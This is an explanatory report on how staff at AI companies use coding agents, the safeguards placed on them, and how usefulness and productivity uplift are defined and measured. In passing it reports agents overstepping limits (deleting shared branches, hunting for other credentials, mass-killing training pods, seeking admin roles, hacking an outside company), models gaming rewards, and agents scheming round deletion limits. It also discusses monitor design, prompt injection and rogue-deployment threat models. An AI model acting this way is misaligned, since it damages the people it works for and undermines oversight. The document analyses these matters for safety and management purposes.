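# What usefulness means for AI companies' own staff who use AI agents

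## How do staff at AI companies use agents, and what limits are placed on them?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and using other software tools. Anthropic sells programmers an agent called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. Both companies' own researchers and engineers use the same tools every day, partly to build their next models. This is usually called internal use or internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal use is a bit broader, since staff also work with models that any customer can buy.

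An engineer might ask an agent to fix a failing test and then rerun a job, such as a training run that crashed overnight, on a cluster (a large group of linked computers). The agent searches the code, changes a function, runs the test, reads the error and changes the function again. Once the test passes, it sends the job to the cluster. The engineer may be busy with something else the whole time. Without limits, the agent would have roughly the same permissions as the engineer, so it could delete anything she can.

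AI companies restrict the agents their staff use. A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. An approval prompt stops the agent until a person allows or refuses an action, though a separate model, called an automated reviewer, can make that decision instead. Companies can also give the agent credentials that open only some systems, monitor it during or after the run, and limit who may use a given model. Any of these safeguards can slow down or stop acceptable work, and the amount of work subject to them has grown very fast.

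### How much work goes through agents

By mid-2026, Codex use at OpenAI was "nearly universal" and Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work there, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues based on usage records. In June 2026, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output as in November 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, cautions that every metric comes from OpenAI itself. Anthropic's figures about itself are also self-reported.

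In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, which cited a September 17 company post. The count covers one platform, so the company's total is presumably higher. Anthropic said it had analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, together they made more than 370 decisions a second, an average of one per agent about every 80 seconds. People cannot approve actions one by one at that rate. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Code generally handled around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

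Anthropic's economists have also compared agents' hours with people's hours. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that agents' logged hours first overtook human hours in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees ran directly had logged six times the hours of the people running them. Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for each person but added up the running time of every agent and sub-agent, leaving out only waits of more than 30 minutes. A single agent working day and night would therefore log more than four times a person's hours. This makes the ratio a poor measure of how much useful work got done, and Diario TI warns against reading it that way.

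The same study found that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for new instructions. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) quotes an engineer who compared supervising agents to looking after several children at once, each with an equal claim on one's attention. Someone supervising agents this way gets approval prompts while their attention is already divided.

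The newest figures, for October 2026, come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. It puts the median researcher's agent use at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. These amounts are based on customer list prices, and running the models probably costs OpenAI less. Measured in time, agent use was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous agent work, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at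 least 16.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives an earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in mid-August. That figure is per human workday, while the October figure of 5.7 is per calendar day. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so the growth since August is much steeper than the two published figures suggest.

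Agents don't do everything well. OpenAI estimates that they succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. The second half of the engineer's request is closer to launching a run.

### What sets staff apart from customers

Staff at AI companies get new models before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises a November 2026 report by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation that spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. The acceleration METR found there came from models Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Because an unreleased model has no track record among outside users, employees learn how it behaves on real work while relying on it for that work.

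Agents used inside an AI company can also reach more than a customer's agent, which works on the customer's code. They may work close to the company's source code, its training clusters and its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Stix and colleagues use "privileged application" to mean putting an internal model to work on especially valuable tasks, such as automating AI research, and "privileged access" to mean the access that people or AI systems inside the company have to the internal model. They also point out that the internal version of a system may run with different safeguards and permissions from the version on sale.

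If a vendor's safeguard annoys a customer, the customer loses the time and can change the setting or the vendor. Inside an AI company, the employer chooses the safeguard and bears both the lost staff time and any internal damage an agent does. In principle, this makes the employer well placed to weigh one loss against the other, however it defines a useful deployment. But the security team that writes a rule and the engineer who waits because of it are usually different people, and the damage can also fall outside the company. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company.

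### Why the limits exist

Most failures are more mundane than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code), issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works much like a password, to an internal compute cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a production database, the kind that live services depend on.

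Anthropic attributes all of these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent took initiative in a way the user had not intended. An eager new employee with too many permissions could have made the same mistakes. The company published examples from the log but no count, so readers can't tell how often such accidents happen.

Overeagerness is one of four causes that Anthropic's engineers plan for. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each released model for it.

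Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. If a company unknowingly used such a system to automate its AI research, the system could gain access and resources unnoticed, and might influence later models. In their other scenario, which doesn't require scheming, a company whose internal AI improves very quickly, out of public sight, could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

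In 2025 this was largely an argument about future systems, but by early 2026 there was some evidence about systems in use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. METR acknowledges as a weakness that any company could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

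### One request, with the safeguards on

Two published descriptions show where the safeguards would act on the engineer's request. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the controls the company applies to its own use of Codex. Anthropic's account of auto mode is weaker evidence of what the company requires of its employees because it describes a product feature, although the company did test that feature on employees' sessions.

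The first limit would determine whether an engineer may use a model at all. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. OpenAI's published list of controls includes configurations that vary by team, but no rule about which staff may use which model. OpenAI does require staff to log in to Codex through the company's own ChatGPT workspace, which ties the session to the company's controls and makes a record of it available.

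The agent starts by reading code. Auto mode allows reading and searching without a check because they change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because version control records them for people to review. At OpenAI, the sandbox either gives Codex read-only access or lets it write only within designated folders. Administrators enforce these limits so that staff cannot override them.

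Next the agent runs the test, which needs a software package from the internet. OpenAI's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks certain others (the published example is the text-sharing site pastebin.com) and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto mode makes an exception for packages the project already lists, treating them as harmless. A separate probe scans results from the web and from commands, and if the text looks like a planted instruction, it attaches a warning before the agent reads it.

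The engineer has not been interrupted so far, but an interruption becomes likely once the agent uses the cluster. OpenAI's example rules let Codex list what is running on a cluster and read the crashed job's logs without approval. Starting a job changes the cluster, and the published rules do not cover it, so it would most likely count as a request to leave the sandbox. In the simplest arrangement, the agent then waits for the engineer to answer an approval prompt. The engineer can approve only this action or every action of that type for the rest of the session.

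People who see many of these prompts stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Both companies have built automated reviewers to take over most of the decisions. OpenAI's reviewer receives the planned action and the recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorisation. The engineer asked for a rerun, so the reviewer would probably approve it.

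Anthropic's reviewer receives less information. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. The designers removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer, and the results because they can contain planted instructions. A quick yes-or-no filter, tuned to err on the side of blocking, runs first, and the model reasons through the case at length only if the filter flags a problem. In this case, if the engineer never named the job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up, because it does not see the results.

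In one incident from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Auto mode is designed to block that kind of guess, and it may also block the agent when an engineer types "the job" while she has three running. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the program shuts it down instead.

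Suppose instead that the cluster rejects the agent's login because its credential only gives access to what one task needs. In another logged incident, an agent that hit such an error began searching configuration files for other credentials, which may well have belonged to other tasks. Auto mode blocks that search too.

While the job runs, the agent saves its fix. Auto mode lets it push to the session's working branch but by default blocks pushes directly to the main version of the code, since those would skip review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

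The companies monitor all of this work, both during a run and afterwards. OpenAI logs the engineer's prompts, the approval decisions, the results of each tool and whatever the network policy blocked. If security software raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI triage agent uses these logs to work out what the engineer asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis. At Anthropic, Mint reports, an online monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. A second system examines activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops slowly across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

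## What does "usefulness" mean when the developer is its own user?

Suppose an automated reviewer blocks an agent from rerunning an engineer's job, and she spends ten minutes sorting it out. No customer is paying for this internal use, so the company can't use willingness to pay to measure what it lost. It has to decide what its agents are for before it can say how much usefulness a safeguard takes away.

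Buck Shlegeris gives four definitions of usefulness in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research about how developers choose safety measures. He usually defines usefulness together with safety, as two things a developer might trade off. "Action risk" in the table is the risk that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe through misaligned actions.

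| Short name | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction risk | The probability that other people cause no catastrophe | The probability that misaligned actions by the developer's AI directly cause no catastrophe |
| Effective serial speed | The developer's rate of progress towards its goals, compared with its rate if it completely ignored action risk | No separate definition |
| Utility without scheming | Expected utility if the model is not scheming | Expected utility if the model is scheming |
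| The developer's own utility | Utility according to the developer's decision procedure | Utility according to the person who wants more safety |

Shlegeris writes that his argument doesn't much depend on which definition a reasonable developer uses, because a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) can describe the developer's choices in any of these terms. The definition does matter a lot to anyone who wants to quantify the value of those ten minutes.

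### How the definitions work

A developer takes action risk by using its AI and inaction risk by holding back. Shlegeris considers a developer that is a year ahead of a competitor and thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. For that developer, internal agents are useful to the extent that they keep it ahead. The engineer's ten minutes matter only if they delay a project, the delay narrows the lead, and the narrower lead makes it more likely that someone else does great harm.

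This definition is appealing because it measures both sides of the trade-off in the same unit. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard that cuts action risk from 3% to 2% and raises inaction risk from 5% to 5.5% is worth having. However, nobody can measure how much ten minutes changes the probability of a catastrophe.

Effective serial speed is much closer to something a company could measure. Shlegeris gives the example of a safety measure that hinders the developer as much as a 20% serial slowdown of all its resources, including both compute (processing power) and labour. Such a slowdown is usually worse than losing 20% of the staff, because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. But to decide whether a safeguard is worth a given slowdown, the developer still needs a model of how its speed affects the risks it cares about.

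Utility without scheming comes from research on AI control, which looks for safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against its developer. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming, much as Stix and colleagues do, as covert misalignment. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the probability that the model is scheming, the value of deploying it is

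p × safety + (1 − p) × usefulness.

At p = 5%, usefulness has 19 times the weight of safety, so a safeguard that reduces usefulness by one unit has to add more than 19 units of safety to be worth using. At p = 25%, it has to add more than three. Evidence about scheming is therefore valuable to a developer even when it leads to no new safeguard. Control researchers often simplify further and measure safety by the probability of catastrophe given that the model is scheming. This assumes that nothing else a scheming model does matters much by comparison.

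Under a narrower definition of scheming, some accidents count as losses of usefulness rather than safety. In Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. *Scheming in the wild* describes coding agents that schemed to get round limits on deleting files, and destroyed important files as a result. If those agents were only trying to finish the task, they were not schemers in Carlsmith's sense, and their deletions would count as a loss of usefulness.

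When the developer and the person pushing for safety disagree, the natural definition of usefulness is the developer's own utility. This includes everything the developer weighs in its decisions, such as revenue, staff morale, or its own fear of misaligned AI. The two sides' utilities overlap, since neither wants an AI takeover.

A company can therefore slow itself down and still gain by its own standards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after it saw the model gaming its rewards. From April it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let the security effort displace research where necessary. These decisions set back progress, but Anthropic presumably judged them worth it, so they count as gains under its own decision procedure.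 The weakness of this definition is that an outsider has to infer the procedure from the company's choices, and then almost any choice looks useful.

### How much a slower agent delays a project

In a 10-week project, agents might work for 4 weeks and people for the other 6, one stage after the other. If a safeguard makes the agent stage take 10% longer, that stage lasts 4.4 weeks and the project lasts 10.4. The company's speed on this project falls to 10/10.4 of what it was, a loss of 3.8%.

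More generally, if agents account for a share f of the project's time and the safeguard lengthens their stage by a fraction x, relative speed is

1 / (1 + f × x).

Here f is 0.4 and x is 0.1. The result is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only one part gets faster. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that a strict bottleneck outside coding caps the uplift from faster coding, though others at METR disagree with his model.

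*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain why companies keep automating. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps limit the speed of the whole project. The same law means that a safeguard on the agents' work can slow a project more as agents take up more of its time, even if the safeguard itself gets no slower. If the human part of the project shrinks from 6 weeks to 1, the agents' share of the time rises to 80%, and the same safeguard now reduces the project's speed by 7.4%.

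The loss can also be zero. Suppose the project still takes 10 weeks, but the agents' 4 weeks of work overlap with 5 weeks in which staff build something the next stage also needs. If the safeguard stretches the agents' work to 4.4 weeks, the next stage still starts on the same day. The safeguard could slow the agents by 25%, to 5 weeks, before it delayed anything. Pistillo and colleagues write that a process can only run as fast as its slowest stage, which is true of stages that run side by side, but stages that follow one another all add to the total time.

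*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for agent output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Interactive sessions are idle about 80% of the time, so the agent works for around 12 minutes in an average hour. Slowing it by 10% would add a little over a minute, and a supervisor who is busy elsewhere when it finishes may never notice the delay.

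An approval prompt is different because it takes up a person's attention, which is already scarce. A safeguard that takes a minute of a person's time can therefore be much more burdensome than one that adds a minute of machine time. But an agent that holds on to processors while it waits may delay a colleague's project, even if the wait doesn't affect its own.

### Compared with what?

So far the safeguarded agent has been compared with the same agent without the safeguard. Suppose people would need 12 weeks to do by hand what the agents do in 4, so the project would take 18 weeks without any agents. At 10.4 weeks, the safeguarded agent is about 73% faster than no agent and 3.8% slower than an unrestricted one. It saves 7.6 weeks, compared with 8 for the unrestricted agent.

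Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to use agents at all should compare with no agent. If it is deciding whether to add one safeguard, it should compare with the agent as it would otherwise run, usually with all the other safeguards on. The choice of baseline can make the same safeguard look harmless or burdensome, so a percentage means very little unless the baseline is given.

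An unrestricted agent may also not be an available option. If the security team would never give one access to the cluster, the alternative to the safeguard is a narrower agent or no agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) relies on this argument. It cites CaMeL, a defence against data theft. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The paper claims that such a defence lets companies deploy agents more widely, and that this more than makes up for the seven-point difference. That is plausible for some companies, but the paper offers it as a prediction, and the test scores measure only the drop in completed tasks.

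Accidents are the other reason not to treat the unrestricted agent as the ideal. An agent that works 4% faster but occasionally wipes out a week of training is not obviously more useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples of actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company, where auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code.

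In the most dramatic case, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes en masse across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is a group of programs that a cluster runs as one unit). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train models. In another case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the remaining case, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. According to Anthropic, Claude each time either found a safer way to continue or checked with the user.

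If safety means avoiding catastrophe, or doing well when the model schemes, then preventing an ordinary accident can only count as usefulness. A lost training run is not a catastrophe in Shlegeris's sense, and an agent can cause that loss without scheming. Preventing the kill counts most directly, because rerunning the jobs would have taken time and processors, with the amount depending on how recently each job had saved its state. The leaked report might have exposed company secrets without delaying any project, so preventing it adds more to the developer's own utility than to its speed. The excessive access would have done no damage by itself, but it would have made a later mistake or theft much worse.

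The safeguard slows the ten-week project by 0.4 weeks. It saves the company time overall if it prevents more than 0.4 weeks of lost work on an average project. We can't tell from the three cases whether Anthropic's reviewer does this, because the company chose them itself and gives neither a total nor an estimate of the damage. Without the reviewer, some of the commands might still have failed, or a colleague might have caught them.

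The definition of effective serial speed is also ambiguous about accidents. Its baseline is a developer that completely ignores action risk, which can be read in two ways. If that developer runs its agents with no safeguards at all, it suffers the accidents, and a good safeguard could push a careful developer's effective speed above 100%. If it ignores only catastrophes, it would still install safeguards that speed up its work overall by protecting training runs. The baseline would already include those safeguards, and only additional ones would count as a slowdown. The second reading fits Shlegeris's use of "action risk" better, but the first is easier to measure. A company that publishes a figure should say which baseline it used.

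### Three awkward cases

Some safeguards annoy staff without delaying any project. These safeguards don't reduce effective serial speed or change inaction risk. They can still reduce the developer's own utility if management cares how its engineers feel, and it probably does, because unhappy engineers can quit.

The irritation may also have consequences later. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, one participant says of the known dangers that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another describes an agent that launched several thousand sub-agents, which forgot their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. These people build agents in general and may not work for AI companies, so this only hints at what AI companies' staff would do. But if irritation leads people to switch off a safeguard, it matters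 even when it doesn't delay this month's project.

If a safeguard slows safety research and capabilities research (work to make models more capable) equally, effective serial speed falls by the same amount whatever the mix of the two. The company reaches each level of capability later, but has done just as much of its own safety research by then. The delay also gives its rivals and safety researchers elsewhere more time. Someone who mainly fears the rivals will see the delay as a serious loss, while someone who mainly fears the company's own models may welcome it. They can't settle this disagreement by measuring speed.

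After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models learn by trial and error. The evaluations are partly how the company finds out what its models might do, so it lost safety information as well as time by pausing them.

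Earlier in the year, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. So part of the apparent delay was repair work that even a developer with no interest in safety might have wanted.

A safeguard's harm is hardest to see in ordinary statistics when it takes minutes of an engineer's time but makes a researcher lose a whole experiment. For example, 100 people might each take three minutes to answer an approval prompt. Ninety-nine of them lose only that time, just under five hours in total. The hundredth is a researcher whose agent reaches the prompt at 11 on Friday night, just before starting a weekend run. She doesn't see the prompt until nine on Monday, so she loses 58 hours of computing.

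A log of time spent on prompts would show the same three minutes for everybody. Effective serial speed would reflect the lost weekend only if other work was waiting for the result or the reserved processors stood idle. To assign the loss a utility, the company would need to know what the experiment was worth, which varies enormously. An average is a poor guide under any of these definitions.

### The trade between safety and usefulness

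Shlegeris intends the definitions for what he calls the safety-usefulness tradeoff model. In it, a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent safeguards that give more protection for the same loss, or increase how much usefulness the developer is willing or able to give up. That larger sacrifice could be anything from adding a monitor to not deploying a model at all.

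One motivation for the model is a rushed but reasonable developer. This developer has exactly the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety and would like to be more careful, but circumstances such as a close competitor force it to keep building and deploying. Shlegeris concludes that if extra capability has diminishing returns, anything that makes such a developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety. He adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

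The other motivation is limited political will. Here the developer cares much less about the risks, and the people who care more have some influence over it. The clearest example is an employee who can threaten to quit. In an efficient bargain, the developer agrees to changes up to some fixed total burden, and the employee chooses the ones she thinks do the most good for the burden they impose. Staff are also fairly well placed to know what to ask for and to check that they got it.

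Shlegeris himself says the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that responds to poorly informed complaints from its employees will adopt whatever quiets the complaints most easily. A company that answers to outside risk assessors will work on whatever those assessors can justify to their audience. Lawmakers may require specific safeguards, chosen in advance and partly for how easily an outsider can verify them, and the company may lobby to change the list. In each case, the company may not adopt the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

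Shlegeris doesn't expect a law capping the yearly risk of AI takeover to work, although it would restore the efficient trade. He thinks companies will impose risks so high that regulators who believed the numbers would act far more drastically, so if a company's assessment puts the risk below a legal limit, he would suspect the assessment. In such cases, he suggests judging proposals by political feasibility. Lost usefulness affects feasibility, but how easy a demand is to understand and verify, and who likes it, may matter more. He thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain.

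The amount of safety gained for a given loss of usefulness can also change. A commenter on the Redwood Research post points out that many monitors can themselves be attacked, so agents with better hacking skills could wipe out much of the benefit of safeguards that now sacrifice little usefulness. A company that set how much usefulness to give up based on last year's evidence might then get much less protection for the same sacrifice.

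Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of situation a company is in. Anthropic says it undertook its April security drive because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. By that account, it resembles the reasonable developer. But it took the measures that followed the July disclosures under public scrutiny, when a company also benefits from being seen to act. Anthropic's post gives reasons for the individual measures but doesn't compare the burden of each one with how much risk it removed.

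Shlegeris still thinks the trade is crucial for small groups of staff trying to get their company to adopt safeguards that take few resources, although he is less hopeful about that approach than he used to be. He suggests that the kind of usefulness relevant to these groups may depend largely on "what's practically convenient at the AI company given its structure".

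## How do AI companies measure what agents add to their staff's work?

A company needs to estimate how much its agents add before it can tell how much a safeguard takes away. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra output or speed that staff get from using AI. Measuring it requires comparing what engineers did with what the same engineers would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

Some studies report extra output and others report time saved, so the same gain can appear as different percentages. An engineer who gets 50% more done in the same hours spends a third less time on each task, and one who gets four times as much done spends 75% less.

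### Asking the staff

The simplest method is to ask people. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, published that December. On average they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. Looking back a year, they put the figures at 28% and 20%. Anthropic says the 50% roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged.)

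About half the respondents answered a post in an internal chat channel. The other 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that staff may have flattered their employer's product. Anthropic asked for respondents' names at the start of the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, so the answers weren't anonymous. It also asked people to recall their AI use of a year earlier in bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 28% is a rough figure.

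The respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done at all without Claude. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, this new work made up roughly 16% of their total work. Asking how much time AI saved on such work makes little sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the gain was a more reliable service, which may be worth far less than four years of an engineer's time.

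In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI at all, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic describes the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its published report on the model's testing. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases.

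Five months later, the company gave a much lower figure for a different quantity. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, Anthropic's August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. Both claims could be true. By Amdahl's law, if agents make a share f of a project four times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

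1 / (1 − f + f/4).

A fourfold gain for individuals doubles the speed of research only if the accelerated work takes up at least two thirds of a research project, with the rest going to things like waiting for training runs. The other explanation is that staff overestimate their own gains, and there is good evidence that developers have done so before.

METR raised that problem when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had used answers from staff to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".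 METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It's worth checking what a company was using a survey to show, because a low estimate of uplift makes a risk report more reassuring, while a high one makes an article about accelerating research more striking.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, asking separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. The median reported change in speed was 3x, but the median reported change in value was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Some of this gap probably comes from people using AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

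### METR's trials

The best-known test of developers' own estimates is now history, because it used AI tools from the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, averaging about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. If they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use nothing. The trial paid them $150 an hour and measured

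S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative S means AI saved time. The developers had predicted −24%, and the measured result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had slowed them down. When the study was over, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting −39% and machine learning researchers −38%.

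Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was predicted to take, so a company that measured productivity by counting lines would have seen a large gain, even though METR measured a loss.

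Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects were old and large, which left less for AI to contribute. Today's agents are also far more capable than those tested. The trial still shows that experienced people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it speeds them up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

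The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

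Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. With AI, four of them take two hours each and the other six take nine hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she keeps those four tasks out of METR's trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial measures only the other six, where the saving is 10%. It then misses most of the benefit because the tasks she left out are the ones where AI saves the most time.

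Hours also became hard to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Both problems would be worse at a company like OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses agents and many researchers run several at once. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the random assignment, but even more of the keen AI users would refuse to join.

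### Counting code

Companies can count the code agents write instead of surveying staff. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reached production.

The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. If at most 20% of the lines came from somewhere other than Claude, those lines could still amount to as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. But engineers with agents are unlikely to type 60% more code by hand than they used to. Anthropic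 explains in a footnote that its system for attributing code has gaps, and that the remainder includes automatically generated files that no person typed. The true human share may therefore be well below 20%.

But even a perfectly measured share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. If Claude writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written, and she spends the time she saves checking it, the share rises but the work isn't finished any sooner. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million code contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Those developers were mostly using older tools than Anthropic's staff, so the ratio may be different at Anthropic.

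Outsiders can also look at the code that AI developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. This is far below Anthropic's 80%, but Anthropic's figure is for its internal codebase, and much AI use leaves no trace. Pull requests with traces of AI were also less likely to get a formal review from another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the paper weights the figures by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of very prolific contributors. A count of pull requests doesn't distinguish those that a colleague has examined from those that nobody has read.

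### Rating the agents' share of research

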